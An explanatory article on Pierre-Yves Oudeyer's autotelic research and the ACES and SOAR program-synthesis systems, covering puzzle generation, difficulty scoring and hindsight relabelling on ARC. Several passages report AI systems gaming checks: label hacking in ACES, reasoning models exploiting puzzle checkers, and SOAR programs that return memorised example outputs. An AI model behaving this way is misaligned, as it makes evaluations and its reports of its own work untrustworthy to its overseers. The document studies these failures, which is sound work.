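# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer on language models that set their own problems and learn from their own search: ACES and SOAR

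## What is an autotelic language model, and what were ACES and SOAR built to do?

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer is a research director at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, and has headed its Flowers team in Bordeaux since 2008. He studies curiosity, asking why children explore when nobody rewards them and how a machine might learn in a similar way. Between 2023 and 2025, he and several colleagues extended this research to large language models in two projects on program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. In ACES (Autotelic CodE Search), a language model invents programming puzzles. In SOAR (Self-improving Operators for Automated program Refinements), a language model tries to solve visual puzzles by writing programs, then trains on its own attempts.

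"Autotelic" comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal), and describes an agent or algorithm that chooses its own goals and pursues them. An autotelic language model is a language model used in a loop where the system picks a goal that no user asked for, the model writes something meant to reach it, and the result informs the next attempt.

### From curious robots to language models

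The idea is much older than language models. In his *Short Bio*, Oudeyer traces his work on curiosity-driven robots back to the Sony Computer Science Laboratory, where he worked from 1999 to 2007. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) uses the example of a baby of eight or nine months, who has spotted a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard, to show why curiosity should help. If the baby only tries to get closer to the box, it crawls to the foot of the cupboard, stretches out an arm and gets no further. It would eventually reach the sweets by forgetting them and going off to play, because over some months it would learn to stand, push chairs about and climb on them. Researchers call a reward deceptive when chasing small improvements in it leads away from the solution.

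Oudeyer's robot example follows the same pattern. A humanoid robot sits before a joystick that drives a toy crane, which can push a ball beyond the robot's reach. If an engineer rewards the robot only when the ball moves, it has almost nothing to learn from, because nearly every random sequence of arm movements earns no reward. In the experiment, the robot instead generated many goals of its own (move the hand this way, push the joystick along that path) and spent its time on those where its learning progress, or rate of improvement, was highest. It first practised moving its hand and happened to hit the joystick, then discovered the crane while practising with the joystick. Within a few hours it could move the ball. This worked partly because of the layout of the scene, where each object acts on the next, so playing with one reveals another. The argument would be weaker for environments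 without such intermediate steps.

A footnote in the same paper describes how the robot can learn from an attempt that misses its goal. If it tries to move its hand right but instead moves it left and nudges the joystick, it can still use the episode to learn how to move left and how to move joysticks. SOAR applies the same idea to failed programs, treating each as a good example of some other goal.

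Oudeyer and three co-authors later set out the general framework. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that reached its journal version in 2022, separate two kinds of built-in motivation. Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for what happens to its predictions, for instance when something surprises it. Competence-based motivation rewards it for achieving goals that it has generated, and this is the kind they call autotelic. They write a goal as a pair

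*g* = (*z*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>g</sub>),

where *z*<sub>g</sub> is a compact description of the goal, such as a target position or a phrase like "find a red object", and *R*<sub>g</sub> is a function that measures progress towards it. In ordinary multi-goal training engineers supply both. An autotelic agent has to generate its own goals and its own learning signal.

Language became part of this research because it makes new goals easy to describe. In his summary of *DeepCuriosity*, a project whose grant from the French research agency ANR later helped to fund SOAR, Oudeyer argues that earlier agents could only pick goals resembling effects they had already seen. Children can recombine words to describe things they have never experienced, then try to bring them about. Large language models are very good at recombining words. Oudeyer's slides, *Open-ended generation of diverse solvable coding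 problems with autotelic generative models*, trace this development from the child as an "autotelic sense-making organism", through robots and some automated laboratory experiments, to ACES. They note that this earlier work used a single goal space defined by hand.

"Autotelic" describes the ACES system as a whole rather than the language model alone, and in a fairly modest sense. In ACES, *z*<sub>g</sub> is a combination of programming skills, such as recursion plus hashing. The researchers fixed the list of skills in advance, and ACES picks a target at random, with equal odds for every combination. This choice doesn't use learning progress, which was central to the robot work. The language model then writes a puzzle for the target but has no part in choosing it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in all curiosity and autotelic methods, an engineered signal or generator still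 defines what counts as progress.

### Mutating at random and aiming at a target

Oudeyer's research connects here with work in evolutionary computing that also stopped optimising a single score. That work began with novelty search, in which the user defines a distance between behaviours and the algorithm keeps whatever behaves differently from what it has found so far, regardless of performance. On deceptive problems, this can outperform a search that optimises the objective directly, but it works poorly in very large spaces of behaviour. Quality-diversity search reintroduced performance by looking for a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind.

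The best-known method of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate with robot designs. Suppose speed is the measure of quality, and the user cares about variety in height and weight. Cutting each dimension in two gives an archive, the store of everything worth keeping, with four compartments, or niches. Part-way through a run it might hold these robots:

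| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 3.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| **Tall** | empty | 2.0 m/s |

The algorithm picks an occupied niche at random, say short and light, and makes a randomly altered copy of the robot in it. It then builds or simulates the copy and measures it. Suppose the copy's speed is 1.5 m/s. If it is tall and light, it goes into the empty niche, even though it is slower than its parent. If it is short and heavy, it replaces the 1.0 m/s robot in that niche. If it is tall and heavy, the algorithm discards it because the robot already there is faster. The algorithm then repeats the process. Weak designs survive as long as they are the best in their niche, and their offspring sometimes land in distant niches, where they outperform every robot bred from those niches' own designs.

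In this loop, an empty niche fills only when a mutation happens to land in it. Mouret and Clune explain that nobody knows in advance which blueprint will produce a tall, light robot, so one has to search among blueprints and see what features the resulting robots have. They add that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if it were possible to take steps directly in the space of features.

A language model changes that situation, at least roughly, because one can ask it for a puzzle that needs recursion and hashing, and it may well write one that needs both. ACES keeps the archive and niches of MAP-Elites but changes what the random draw is for. MAP-Elites draws a niche to supply a parent, whereas ACES draws a target niche for the new puzzle, often an empty one, and gives the model puzzles from nearby niches as examples to build on. Oudeyer's slides present MAP-Elites as a special case of the goal-exploration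 methods he had developed for robots, which makes the two look closer than they are in practice. The whole case for ACES over its evolutionary rivals depends on drawing a target rather than a parent, and so on how often the model produces a puzzle that belongs in the target niche.

### Two kinds of problem that a computer can check

A system that builds on its own output needs a way to tell good output from bad, or its mistakes will accumulate. ACES and SOAR both use problems where much of this checking can be done by running a program.

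ACES uses Python programming puzzles, a format from Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021), in *Programming Puzzles*. A puzzle is a short function *f* that inspects a proposed answer and returns True or False. A solution is a second function *g* that produces an answer, and it counts as correct when f(g()) = True. One puzzle in their dataset, P3, asks for the decimal digits of 8<sup>88</sup> cut into strings of length eight. With the variables renamed, the puzzle and its solution look like this:

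```python
def f(parts):
    return "".join(parts) == str(8**88) and all(len(p) == 8 for p in parts)

def g():
    digits = str(8**88)
    return [digits[i:i+8] for i in range(0, 80, 8)]
```

The number 8<sup>88</sup> has 80 digits, so *g* returns ten strings, beginning with "29642774" and "84475294". The checker joins the strings and tests first that the result matches the full number, then that every string has eight characters. A list of 80 single digits would fail only the second test, while the same ten strings in another order would fail the first.

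The solver sees the source code of *f*, which is the entire problem, so there is no English wording to misread, no hidden tests and no need for an answer key. P3's puzzles range from joining strings, through the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs (255 moves), to factoring large integers and other problems that were open when the dataset appeared. An answer can be checked quickly, which is the defining property of the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, but finding one may be very hard.

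A fast, exact check also makes repeated guessing worthwhile, since a thousand tries help only if the interpreter can identify one that works. Schuster and colleagues found that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved up to 18% of 397 problems with one try per problem and 80% with a thousand.

SOAR works on a different kind of puzzle. François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), as a test of how well a person or a machine copes with unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, and then one more input grid, occasionally two or three. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing output, including its size, with every cell right. There are ten colours, stored as the digits 0 to 9, and grids range from 1×1 to 30×30. A toy task with 2×2 grids might be:

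```
              input      output
example 1      1 0        0 1
               0 0        0 0

example 2      2 3        3 2
               0 0        0 0

test           0 5         ?
               6 0
```

The first pair fits both a quarter turn clockwise and a left-to-right flip, but the second pair rules out the turn. Flipping the test grid gives 5 0 on top and 0 6 below. The rule can be written as one line of code that reverses each row.

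Chollet suggested that researchers treat ARC as a program synthesis problem. In SOAR, the language model writes a Python function, and the system runs it on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs. SOAR's experiments use the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. People find most of these tasks manageable. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the benchmark's private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a yearly contest based on ARC. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

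In both domains, a Python interpreter checks each program by running it, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. This is more reliable than the common practice of having one model grade another, which can give a fluent wrong answer a good mark. For a P3 puzzle, the check is conclusive, because *f* defines success and a solution is correct if f(g()) = True. For an ARC task, matching the examples is only evidence that a program is correct. A program that stored the two example outputs above and returned them on request would pass both examples but fail on the test grid. Running a puzzle also doesn't show which skills it exercises, so ACES uses semantic descriptors, which are plain-language labels that a language model assigns. ACES therefore checks its puzzles' correctness by execution, but its measure of their variety depends partly on a model's judgment.

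### The two papers and their claims

ACES first appeared in October 2023. A heavily rewritten version, *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023), followed in May 2024 and went to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year. It is by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas, Gaia Molinaro, Oudeyer and Laetitia Teodorescu. Teodorescu was also first author of *Codeplay*, a sibling project with Colas, Oudeyer and others that turns the same idea into a game between an agent that sets programming problems and an agent that solves them. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) presented SOAR in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* at ICML, another leading conference. Colas and Oudeyer jointly supervised the SOAR paper, which took second place, worth $20,000, in the paper awards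 that ARC Prize (2025) announced.

ACES was built to generate problems, whereas most of the field builds machines that solve them. Its intended uses include exercises fitted to a learner, training material for other models, and benchmarks that get harder as models improve. The usual method, which the ACES paper traces to work such as *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (2022), is to show a model a few existing puzzles and ask for more. The paper objects that this keeps drawing from one fixed distribution, so the results are only as new and as good as the training data. ACES instead targets chosen combinations of skills and reuses each success as an example for the next attempt, which the paper claims yields more varied and harder puzzles. This matters only if the variety is useful and is real rather than a by-product of the labels. Oudeyer goes further on his home page,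 writing of ACES that "these self created problems also allow generative models to self-improve".

SOAR addresses a weakness that Pourcel and colleagues also find in ACES and similar systems. The language model in these systems is fixed, so it doesn't get better at searching however long it searches, and extra attempts bring less and less. SOAR therefore alternates between searching for programs and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on what the search produced, including failures. By the strict definition this is not autotelic, since the tasks come from a benchmark. Pourcel and colleagues mention generating new problems only as a possible next step, with a reference back to ACES. SOAR claims that a model can become better at solving problems by learning from its own search, without human-written solutions. It reports large gains on ARC, solving up to 52% of the public test tasks.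 It is harder to tell how much of that comes from the model improving itself, because the final figure pools the answers of five models and comes after further training on the test tasks themselves.

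## How does ACES invent puzzles, and is their diversity real and useful?

ACES at first aimed only for variety. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for Python puzzles that required different combinations of ten programming skills, and kept every puzzle that came with a working solution. The 2024 version used twenty skills, replaced ChatGPT with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and aimed for difficulty as well as variety. Most of what follows concerns the 2024 version, though the most awkward result comes from the first.

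### One cycle of the search

The twenty skills run from string manipulation and recursion to graph theory and hashing. A niche is a combination of up to five of them, so the number of niches is

C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) + C(20,4) + C(20,5) = 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,699,

where C(20,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* skills from twenty. Counting the empty combination as well gives 21,700, though no puzzle can land there, because the labelling model has to name at least one skill. About 71% of these niches have five skills and another 22% have four. Since every niche has the same chance of being the target, more than nine prompts in ten ask for a puzzle that needs four or five skills at once. This pushes the search towards elaborate puzzles before difficulty even enters into it.

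Suppose, for simplicity, that the draw gives recursion plus hashing. ACES finds the three nearest niches that already hold puzzles, where distance is the number of skills on which two combinations differ. The combination of recursion, hashing and sorting is one step away, and recursion with sorting is two. ACES fills the prompt with example puzzles from these niches, favouring the harder ones, along with their descriptions, skills and difficulty scores out of 100. The prompt's instructions are to write five new puzzles that are harder than the examples, with scores between 90 and 100, and that need exactly the target skills.

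Llama 3 70B then makes 50 attempts at each new puzzle. Its prompt shows two solved puzzles followed by the checker *f* of the new one, and asks for a solution *g*. If all 50 attempts fail, ACES throws the puzzle away. Otherwise it computes a difficulty score, which Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *ACES*, define as a linearly decreasing function of the solver's success rate:

difficulty = 100 × (1 − *s*/50),

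where *s* is the number of successful attempts. Two successes give a score of 96, 25 give 50, and a puzzle that the model solves every time scores 0. The highest score a surviving puzzle can have is 98, for a single success.

Some filter of this kind is necessary, because a very hard puzzle and an impossible one can both produce 50 failures. But it also discards many of the hard puzzles that ACES is meant to find. If the solver's true success rate on a puzzle is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, so ACES discards more than a third of such puzzles. Over 99% of puzzles get through at a true rate of 10%, but only 22% do at 0.5%. More attempts would keep more of the hardest puzzles, and Pourcel and colleagues list this as one way to make the resulting collection harder, but it takes a lot of compute. Fifty attempts at each of the 6,400 puzzles in one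 run already come to 320,000 attempts.

ACES then runs two more prompts on the puzzles that remain. In the first, a language model describes in a sentence or two what a solution has to achieve. In the second, the model plays an assistant to a professor who wants to assess the variety of puzzles for a Python course, and it picks one to five skills from the list. ACES files the puzzle under those skills, even when they differ from the target. A puzzle that misses its target can therefore still fill an empty niche, much as Oudeyer's robot could learn something from moving its hand the wrong way. Pourcel and colleagues wrote of the first version that reaching the target was "not that important" so long as the puzzle was valid and fell into a new niche.

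### What the search produced

The 2024 experiments compared ACES with three other ways of generating puzzles. The researchers ran each method with three random seeds, with 6,400 attempted puzzles per run. The main alternative, ELM, is a form of MAP-Elites in which a language model makes the mutations.

| Method | What the model receives | Target skills? | What defines a niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACES | puzzles from niches near the target | yes | skill labels |
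| ELM | a stored puzzle to mutate, plus examples | no | skill labels |
| ELM-CVT | a stored puzzle to mutate, plus examples | no | regions of an embedding space |
| Static Gen | puzzles from P3's training set | no | no niches |

An embedding model turns code into a long list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. ELM-CVT divides the space of these lists into regions and tries to fill them. Static Gen is the method from *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*. ELM is the most informative comparison because it uses the same skill labels as ACES but has no targets.

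ACES filled about 700 niches, far more than its rivals. That is only 3% of the 21,700 niches, but a run of 6,400 puzzles could not have filled most of them. At five puzzles per prompt, the run had 1,280 targets. A generator that always hit its target with a solvable puzzle would fill about 1,240 new niches, because a few targets would repeat. By that standard, 700 is respectable, but it doesn't show how often the model hit its target, because puzzles that miss their target can also fill niches.

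In the first version of ACES, much of the diversity seems to have come from the skill labels, and targeting had a smaller effect than the name "autotelic" might suggest. Pourcel and colleagues found that ACES and the untargeted search with skill labels both explored far beyond the niches of P3's training puzzles, while the search based on embeddings mostly stayed within them. ACES differed from the other searches in spreading its puzzles more evenly over the niches.

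Eleven code-writing models averaged a pass@1 of 60% on existing benchmarks and 19% on the puzzles from ACES, which is the basis for the claim that these puzzles are three times as challenging. ACES kept and ranked the puzzles according to Llama 3 70B's failures, so a low score from that model alone would have meant little. The average over eleven models is better evidence because it shows that much of the difficulty carries over to models that had no part in the selection. The 2024 paper is inconsistent about one individual score, 47%, which its introduction gives to Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral, and its results section gives to Llama 3 70B. A score for Llama 3 70B would need separate treatment anyway, because the set contains only puzzles that it had solved at least once.

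### How far to trust the labels

The count of 700 niches is only as good as the labeller. The researchers checked it against 60 puzzles that they had tagged by hand, and it reached an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines precision (the share of assigned skills that a puzzle really needs) with recall (the share of needed skills that the labeller finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

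A perfect labeller scores 1. If precision and recall were both 0.73, about one in four assigned skills would be wrong and about one in four needed skills would be missing. That error rate is tolerable for a single label but much worse for a niche, which is a combination of skills. If a puzzle were assigned five skills and errors were independent, the chance that it needs all five would be 0.73<sup>5</sup>, or about 21%. This is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and 60 puzzles are a small sample. Even so, two puzzles in different niches may well need the same skills.

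Pourcel and colleagues argue that labelling is hard for people too, and that labels need not be perfect to drive a search towards variety. That is true of the search, but the same labels are also used to measure how varied the results are. Random mistakes still wouldn't easily explain why ACES fills more niches than ELM, because both use the same labeller and the mistakes would affect them alike.

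Label hacking is more troubling because it could favour ACES in particular. It happens when the generating model gets its puzzles filed under skills they don't need. For example, a puzzle might only require sorting a list, but mention a graph and a hash table in its text. An ACES prompt lists the skills the puzzle should have, which makes it easy for the model to mention them without using them. This can happen without any intention to cheat, or even any training. Once a mislabelled puzzle is in the archive, ACES can use it as an example of skills it doesn't require, and later puzzles may copy the fault.

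According to the 2024 paper, the episode happened in preliminary experiments. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people working on them, cite ACES as a case of language models manipulating a labelling system "to maximize perceived performance". They appear to place the episode in a run seeded with only three puzzles, and to describe a different fix from the one in the 2024 paper. Where it happened matters because a fault in an early prototype need not have affected the published runs. The generator might also have exploited the difficulty score, but Pourcel and colleagues say they did not observe this.

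The best evidence that the variety is real therefore comes from measurements that use no skill labels. In the 2024 experiments, the puzzles from ACES were further apart, on average, in embedding spaces that the search had not optimised. Results for the first version were slightly more mixed, with ACES ahead in two of three embedding spaces and the untargeted search with skill labels ahead in the third. Distance between embeddings is a crude measure that may reflect length or coding style as well as ideas, and the researchers noticed that ACES wrote longer puzzles than Static Gen. But label hacking alone could hardly produce these results. ACES seems to generate more varied puzzles than its rivals, though the number of niches probably overstates how many distinct kinds there are.

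### Training on the puzzles

In 2023, Pourcel and colleagues tested whether more diverse puzzles make better training material. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, a small model with three billion parameters, on the puzzles from each method and measured how many puzzles in P3's test set it could solve within one to ten attempts. The model trained on Static Gen's puzzles did best, although those puzzles were the least diverse by every measure they used.

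They reply that ACES was built to maximise diversity, not to raise scores on a particular test. Static Gen draws all of its examples from P3's training set, so its puzzles stay close to P3, while many of the other methods' puzzles are further away. This explanation is reasonable, but their follow-up analysis gives it little support. They compared the trained models' scores with several measures of how well each training set covered the region of the P3 test puzzles, and found no significant correlation with any of them. Training sets with more valid puzzles, more niches and more spread in one embedding space did go with lower scores, but Static Gen accounted for most of that pattern, so it doesn't show that diversity lowers scores in general.

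The researchers suspected a subtler cause. In a good P3 puzzle, the solution *g* does the hard work. In many generated puzzles, that work had moved into the checker *f*, leaving *g* to do little more than supply an input. A sample mutation in the paper's appendix, which turns a puzzle about word prefixes into one about square numbers, shows how badly this can go. With the variables renamed and the description left out, its checker is:

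```python
from math import isqrt

def f(n, numbers=[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]):
    for k in numbers:
        if isqrt(k)**2 == k:
            return n % k == 0
    return False
```

The function finds the first square number in the list and tests whether *n* is divisible by it. That number is 1, so any integer is a correct answer. The accompanying *g* searches the list for a square and returns 1, but 7 would also be correct. The Python interpreter accepts the pair as valid, and a labeller may reasonably note that it involves number theory, but a model that trains on it learns almost nothing about finding answers.

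The difficulty score in the 2024 version should help here. A solver would get this puzzle right nearly every time, so its score would be close to 0 and ACES would seldom choose it as an example. The rewritten paper of May 2024 does not report repeating the training experiment with the harder puzzles. In a summary published a year later, Pourcel and colleagues say that models fine-tuned on ACES data do better on challenging tests than models trained on other synthetic data, and that the advantage grows with the difficulty of the test. They give no figures there for the size of the effect.

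*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* found that a model improved after fine-tuning on puzzles it had written and solutions an interpreter had verified. This gives some support to Oudeyer's remark that self-created problems let models improve themselves. But the puzzles in that study came from the method ACES was meant to surpass, and the 2023 experiment gives no reason to think that the extra diversity helped.

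### Testing other models on the puzzles

The case for ACES as a source of benchmarks is stronger. Public benchmarks become less reliable as their problems leak into training data, because a high score may then partly reflect memory. Pourcel and colleagues report that models' scores on ACES puzzles correlate more strongly with their scores on LiveCodeBench, which they treat as free of such leaks, than with their scores on the older and possibly saturated HumanEval. In his slides, Oudeyer puts the correlation at about the level found between good human-made benchmarks, and calls ACES "promising" as an automatic benchmark generator. Some correlation is expected, because stronger models tend to do better on any coding test. The difference between the two correlations is better evidence, because general ability alone would not obviously produce it.

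The 19% average comes from 2024 models and is weak evidence about today's. In principle this is easy to fix by running ACES again with a stronger generator and solver. However, ACES keeps only puzzles that the chosen solver can solve at least once in 50 attempts, so it cannot certify a problem well beyond that solver's ability.

Pourcel and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the puzzles. First, each puzzle comes with a single set of arguments. The prompt asks for a solution that would work for any arguments, but the check runs only on that set, so a *g* that returns a fixed answer can pass as easily as a general algorithm. Second, the difficulty score measures how often the solver fails, and a solver can fail because the checker is confusing or badly written rather than because the problem needs a clever idea.

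A badly written checker can also make a puzzle too easy, as with the square numbers, and this matters more now that models are better at finding loopholes. Pourcel (2026), in *Reasoning to Cheat*, ran about 80 downloadable models on hard Python problems from ACES and separated genuine solutions from those that exploited the test. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cheated far more than the others. A raw pass@1 on such puzzles therefore combines the ability to solve the problem with the ability to exploit the checker, and a benchmark built with ACES has to distinguish the two.

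The Flowers team intends to extend the benchmark idea beyond programming. Inria's call for doctoral candidates, *Autotelic Exploration for Automatic Evaluation of Large Generative AI Models*, proposes using ACES to look for weaknesses in AI models as well as to measure their skills. The system would also learn from earlier rounds which niches are likely to be most informative, instead of drawing targets blindly. This would bring back something like the learning progress that guided Oudeyer's robots.

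## How does SOAR learn from programs that failed?

Pourcel and colleagues measured how soon extra attempts stop improving a search whose language model stays fixed, as it does in ACES. They tested five downloadable models on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The smallest, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, has seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and solved 1% of the tasks with one attempt at each. With 6,000 attempts per task it solved 5.6%, or 14.25% when half of those attempts were used to repair earlier programs. Its score stopped rising after about 5,200 attempts. Using a bigger model also helped less and less. Going from 32 billion to 123 billion parameters raised the score only from 25.25% to 26.25%.

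Between searches, SOAR therefore trains the model on programs that the model itself has written. The difficulty is that nearly all of those programs are wrong.

### The search phase

For each task, the model first writes 3,000 programs independently. Its prompt contains the task's example pairs, the test input and a solution to another task, along with an instruction to write a Python function that turns each input grid into its output. The system runs every program on the example inputs and records its example accuracy, the share of examples it gets right.

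The model then makes 3,000 refinements. This time the prompt includes an earlier program and the grids it produced, each marked correct or incorrect. In a sample from the paper's appendix, a 3×3 grid has to become a 9×9 grid, with a copy of the whole pattern in place of each coloured cell. The first program enlarges each cell into a solid 3×3 block and fails all five examples, while the repaired program copies the pattern.

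With thousands of flawed programs to choose from, the system has to decide which to repair next. Always picking the one with the highest accuracy risks getting stuck on a program that is nearly right but beyond repair. SOAR uses REX, a method from Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each program is a machine, trying to repair it is a pull of the lever, and every repair adds a new machine to the row. For each program, REX draws a random number from the distribution

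Beta(1 + *C* × *h*, 1 + *C* × (1 − *h*) + *N*),

where *h* is the program's example accuracy, *N* is the number of failed attempts to repair it, and *C* is a constant, which SOAR sets to 20. The program with the highest draw goes to the model for repair. A Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1, and here their average is (1 + 20*h*)/(22 + *N*). A program that passes two of three examples starts with an average of 0.65, against 0.35 for one that passes a single example. After 19 failed repairs, the first program's average has also fallen to 0.35, and the two are about equally likely to come next. These numbers are far too optimistic as forecasts of success, but REX only needs them to rank the programs.

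On 40 ARC tasks, Tang and colleagues found that the procedure had only a modest advantage, with the best earlier method needing 1.1 to 1.6 times as many calls to the language model. SOAR speeds it up by requesting four repairs per prompt and running four separate searches in parallel. It also drops programs that crash on an input grid, since a crash gives the model little useful information. Sampling or refinement stops early if 100 programs for a task pass every example, so 6,000 programs is the maximum.

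Finally, the programs vote. Each one has also produced a grid for the test input, and the system groups together all the programs that produced the same grid. ARC allows two answers, so SOAR submits the two grids with the most weight. Pourcel and colleagues give two different formulas for this weight. In the main text, it is the sum of the example accuracies of all the programs in the group. In the appendix, it is the number of programs plus 1,000 times their mean accuracy. The two can disagree, as in this invented case with three candidate grids:

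| Test grid | Programs that produced it | Examples each passes | Weight, main text | Weight, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| B | 300 | 2 of 3 | 200 | 967 |
| C | 200 | 2 of 3 | 133 | 867 |

With the main text's formula, SOAR would submit B and C and drop the only grid that comes from a program consistent with all the examples. With the appendix's formula, it would submit A and B. The appendix's formula is more likely to match the code, because the appendix sets it out as a step-by-step algorithm and uses the same constant again for test-time training. The rest of this section therefore uses the appendix's formula.

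Giving accuracy so much weight can reward programs that pass every example by cheating. The researchers found that some of the programs SOAR collected measured the size of the input grid and returned a stored copy of the matching example output. They note that a simple filter can catch these programs by checking whether their outputs appear in their own code.

### Hindsight relabelling

SOAR's training material starts with ARC's 400 public training tasks, whose test answers are available. If the model trained only on programs that solved their tasks, it would learn nothing from most tasks, because search finds no correct program for them.

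The solution is the same one that let Oudeyer's robot learn from movements that missed their goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) built it into a training algorithm for robot arms. The algorithm stores each attempt a second time, as a good example of how to reach the outcome it actually had.

With programs, that outcome is easy to find by running the code. Take the toy task from earlier, where the rule is to mirror each grid from left to right. Suppose the model writes a program that flips the grid from top to bottom instead:

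```python
def transform(grid):
    return grid[::-1]
```

It fails both examples:

```
              input     wanted    produced
example 1      1 0       0 1        0 0
               0 0       0 0        1 0

example 2      2 3       3 2        0 0
               0 0       0 0        2 3
```

SOAR replaces the "wanted" column with the "produced" column. This creates a new task, in which 1 0 over 0 0 becomes 0 0 over 1 0, and so on. The program above solves this new task, so the model trains on the task and program as it would on any solved task. It learns that when grids change in this way, it should write a program that flips the rows, which may help when a real task calls for a vertical flip.

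No person or second model has to check the new pair, because the program defines the answer. But the new task may not be interesting. For example, a program that turns every grid black becomes a correct solution to the task of turning every grid black.

Relabelling also doesn't help when a program passes all the examples but gets the test grid wrong. It replaces only the example outputs, and the prompt never shows an output for the test input, so the relabelled task is identical to the original and the model trains on a wrong solution as though it were right. On the training tasks, SOAR can limit this because it has the test answers and can rank such programs below fully correct ones.

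### Fine-tuning and starting again

With up to 6,000 programs for each of 400 tasks, one round of search can produce 2.4 million relabelled pairs. To save computation, SOAR keeps at most 50 per task, or 20,000 in all. It selects the 25 programs that got the most grids right and, for variety, the 25 that got the fewest right. If search has solved a task many times, the best 25 will be real solutions, and relabelling leaves them unchanged.

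The model then trains to make these programs more likely. In symbols, fine-tuning minimises the loss

*L*(θ) = E[−log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*f* | *x*<sub>train</sub>, *y*<sub>train</sub>, *x*<sub>test</sub>)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over all the training pairs. *P*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model would write program *f* when shown the example inputs *x*<sub>train</sub>, the example outputs *y*<sub>train</sub> and the test input *x*<sub>test</sub>. For a relabelled pair, *y*<sub>train</sub> holds the grids that *f* really produced. If the model gives the row-flipping program a probability of 1%, that pair contributes a loss of 4.6, and if training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7.

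Refinement has a similar loss,

*L*(θ) = E[−log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*f*<sup>+</sup> | *f*, *x*<sub>test</sub>, *x*<sub>train</sub>, *y*<sub>train</sub>, *y*<sub>synth</sub>)].

Here *f* is a failed program, *y*<sub>synth</sub> is what it produced, and *f*<sup>+</sup> is a repair that solved the task. SOAR again keeps up to 50 cases per task, balanced across programs that were completely wrong, partly right, mostly right, and right on the examples but wrong on the test. This half of the training uses no relabelling. The failed program appears only as something to fix, and the model learns from repairs that reached the real answer. So SOAR needs no human-written programs, but it does rely on the answer grids that come with the training tasks.

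After fine-tuning, the improved model runs the next search, but each new round of fine-tuning starts again from the original model. Only the growing archive of programs carries over, so a bad round of training can't damage later models except through the programs it leaves behind. When two programs are equally accurate, SOAR gives priority to the shorter one, because the researchers noticed that training on long programs made the model slower to run. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer have released five million of the resulting solutions in *SOAR-ARC Models*, some to real ARC tasks and some to relabelled ones.

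### Training on the test tasks

The researchers ran four rounds on the training tasks. They then pooled the programs from all five models and trained a fresh copy of each original model on a selection from the pool. These models were the starting point for two rounds of test-time training on the 400 evaluation tasks.

Test-time training uses the worked examples of those tasks but not their hidden answers. The search runs as before, but SOAR cannot check which programs are correct, so it uses the vote to choose 25 programs to treat as the best. It draws more programs from the groups with more voting weight, and within each group it favours programs that pass more examples. It then adds 25 poor programs, relabels the whole selection and fine-tunes the model to sample better. It does not train the model to refine programs at this stage. The researchers suggest that relabelling might make refinement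 training possible without the hidden answers, but they leave it for future work.

Even when the model has never solved a task, this gives it correct examples of what various operations do to that task's grids. But SOAR can no longer detect a program that passes the examples and fails on the test grid, and if that program wins the vote, training makes the model more likely to produce it again. Overall, the procedure added three to five percentage points, depending on the model.

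### What SOAR takes from CodeIt

SOAR was not the first system to relabel failed ARC programs. Butt, Manczak and colleagues (2024), in *CodeIt*, had already alternated between writing programs for ARC tasks and training on the relabelled results. Their system even searched on the evaluation tasks from the start, using only the worked examples, which is close to what SOAR does in its last two rounds. The differences lie mostly in how much help the system gets from people and in what the model learns to do:

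| | CodeIt | SOAR |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | a special language that a person designed for ARC | Python |
| Models | one, with 220 million parameters | five, with 7 to 123 billion |
| Solutions supplied at the start | one for each of the 400 training tasks, plus mutated copies | none |
| Repairs failed programs | no | yes |
| Choice of training examples | random draws from its whole store, favouring programs that pass more examples | up to 50 per task for sampling and 50 for refinement |
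| Each round of training | continues with the same model | restarts from the original model |

The special language CodeIt uses matters a good deal because it has ready-made functions for operations such as mirroring a grid. SOAR's models have to write such functions themselves, but they have seen vast amounts of Python and are at least thirty times larger than CodeIt's.

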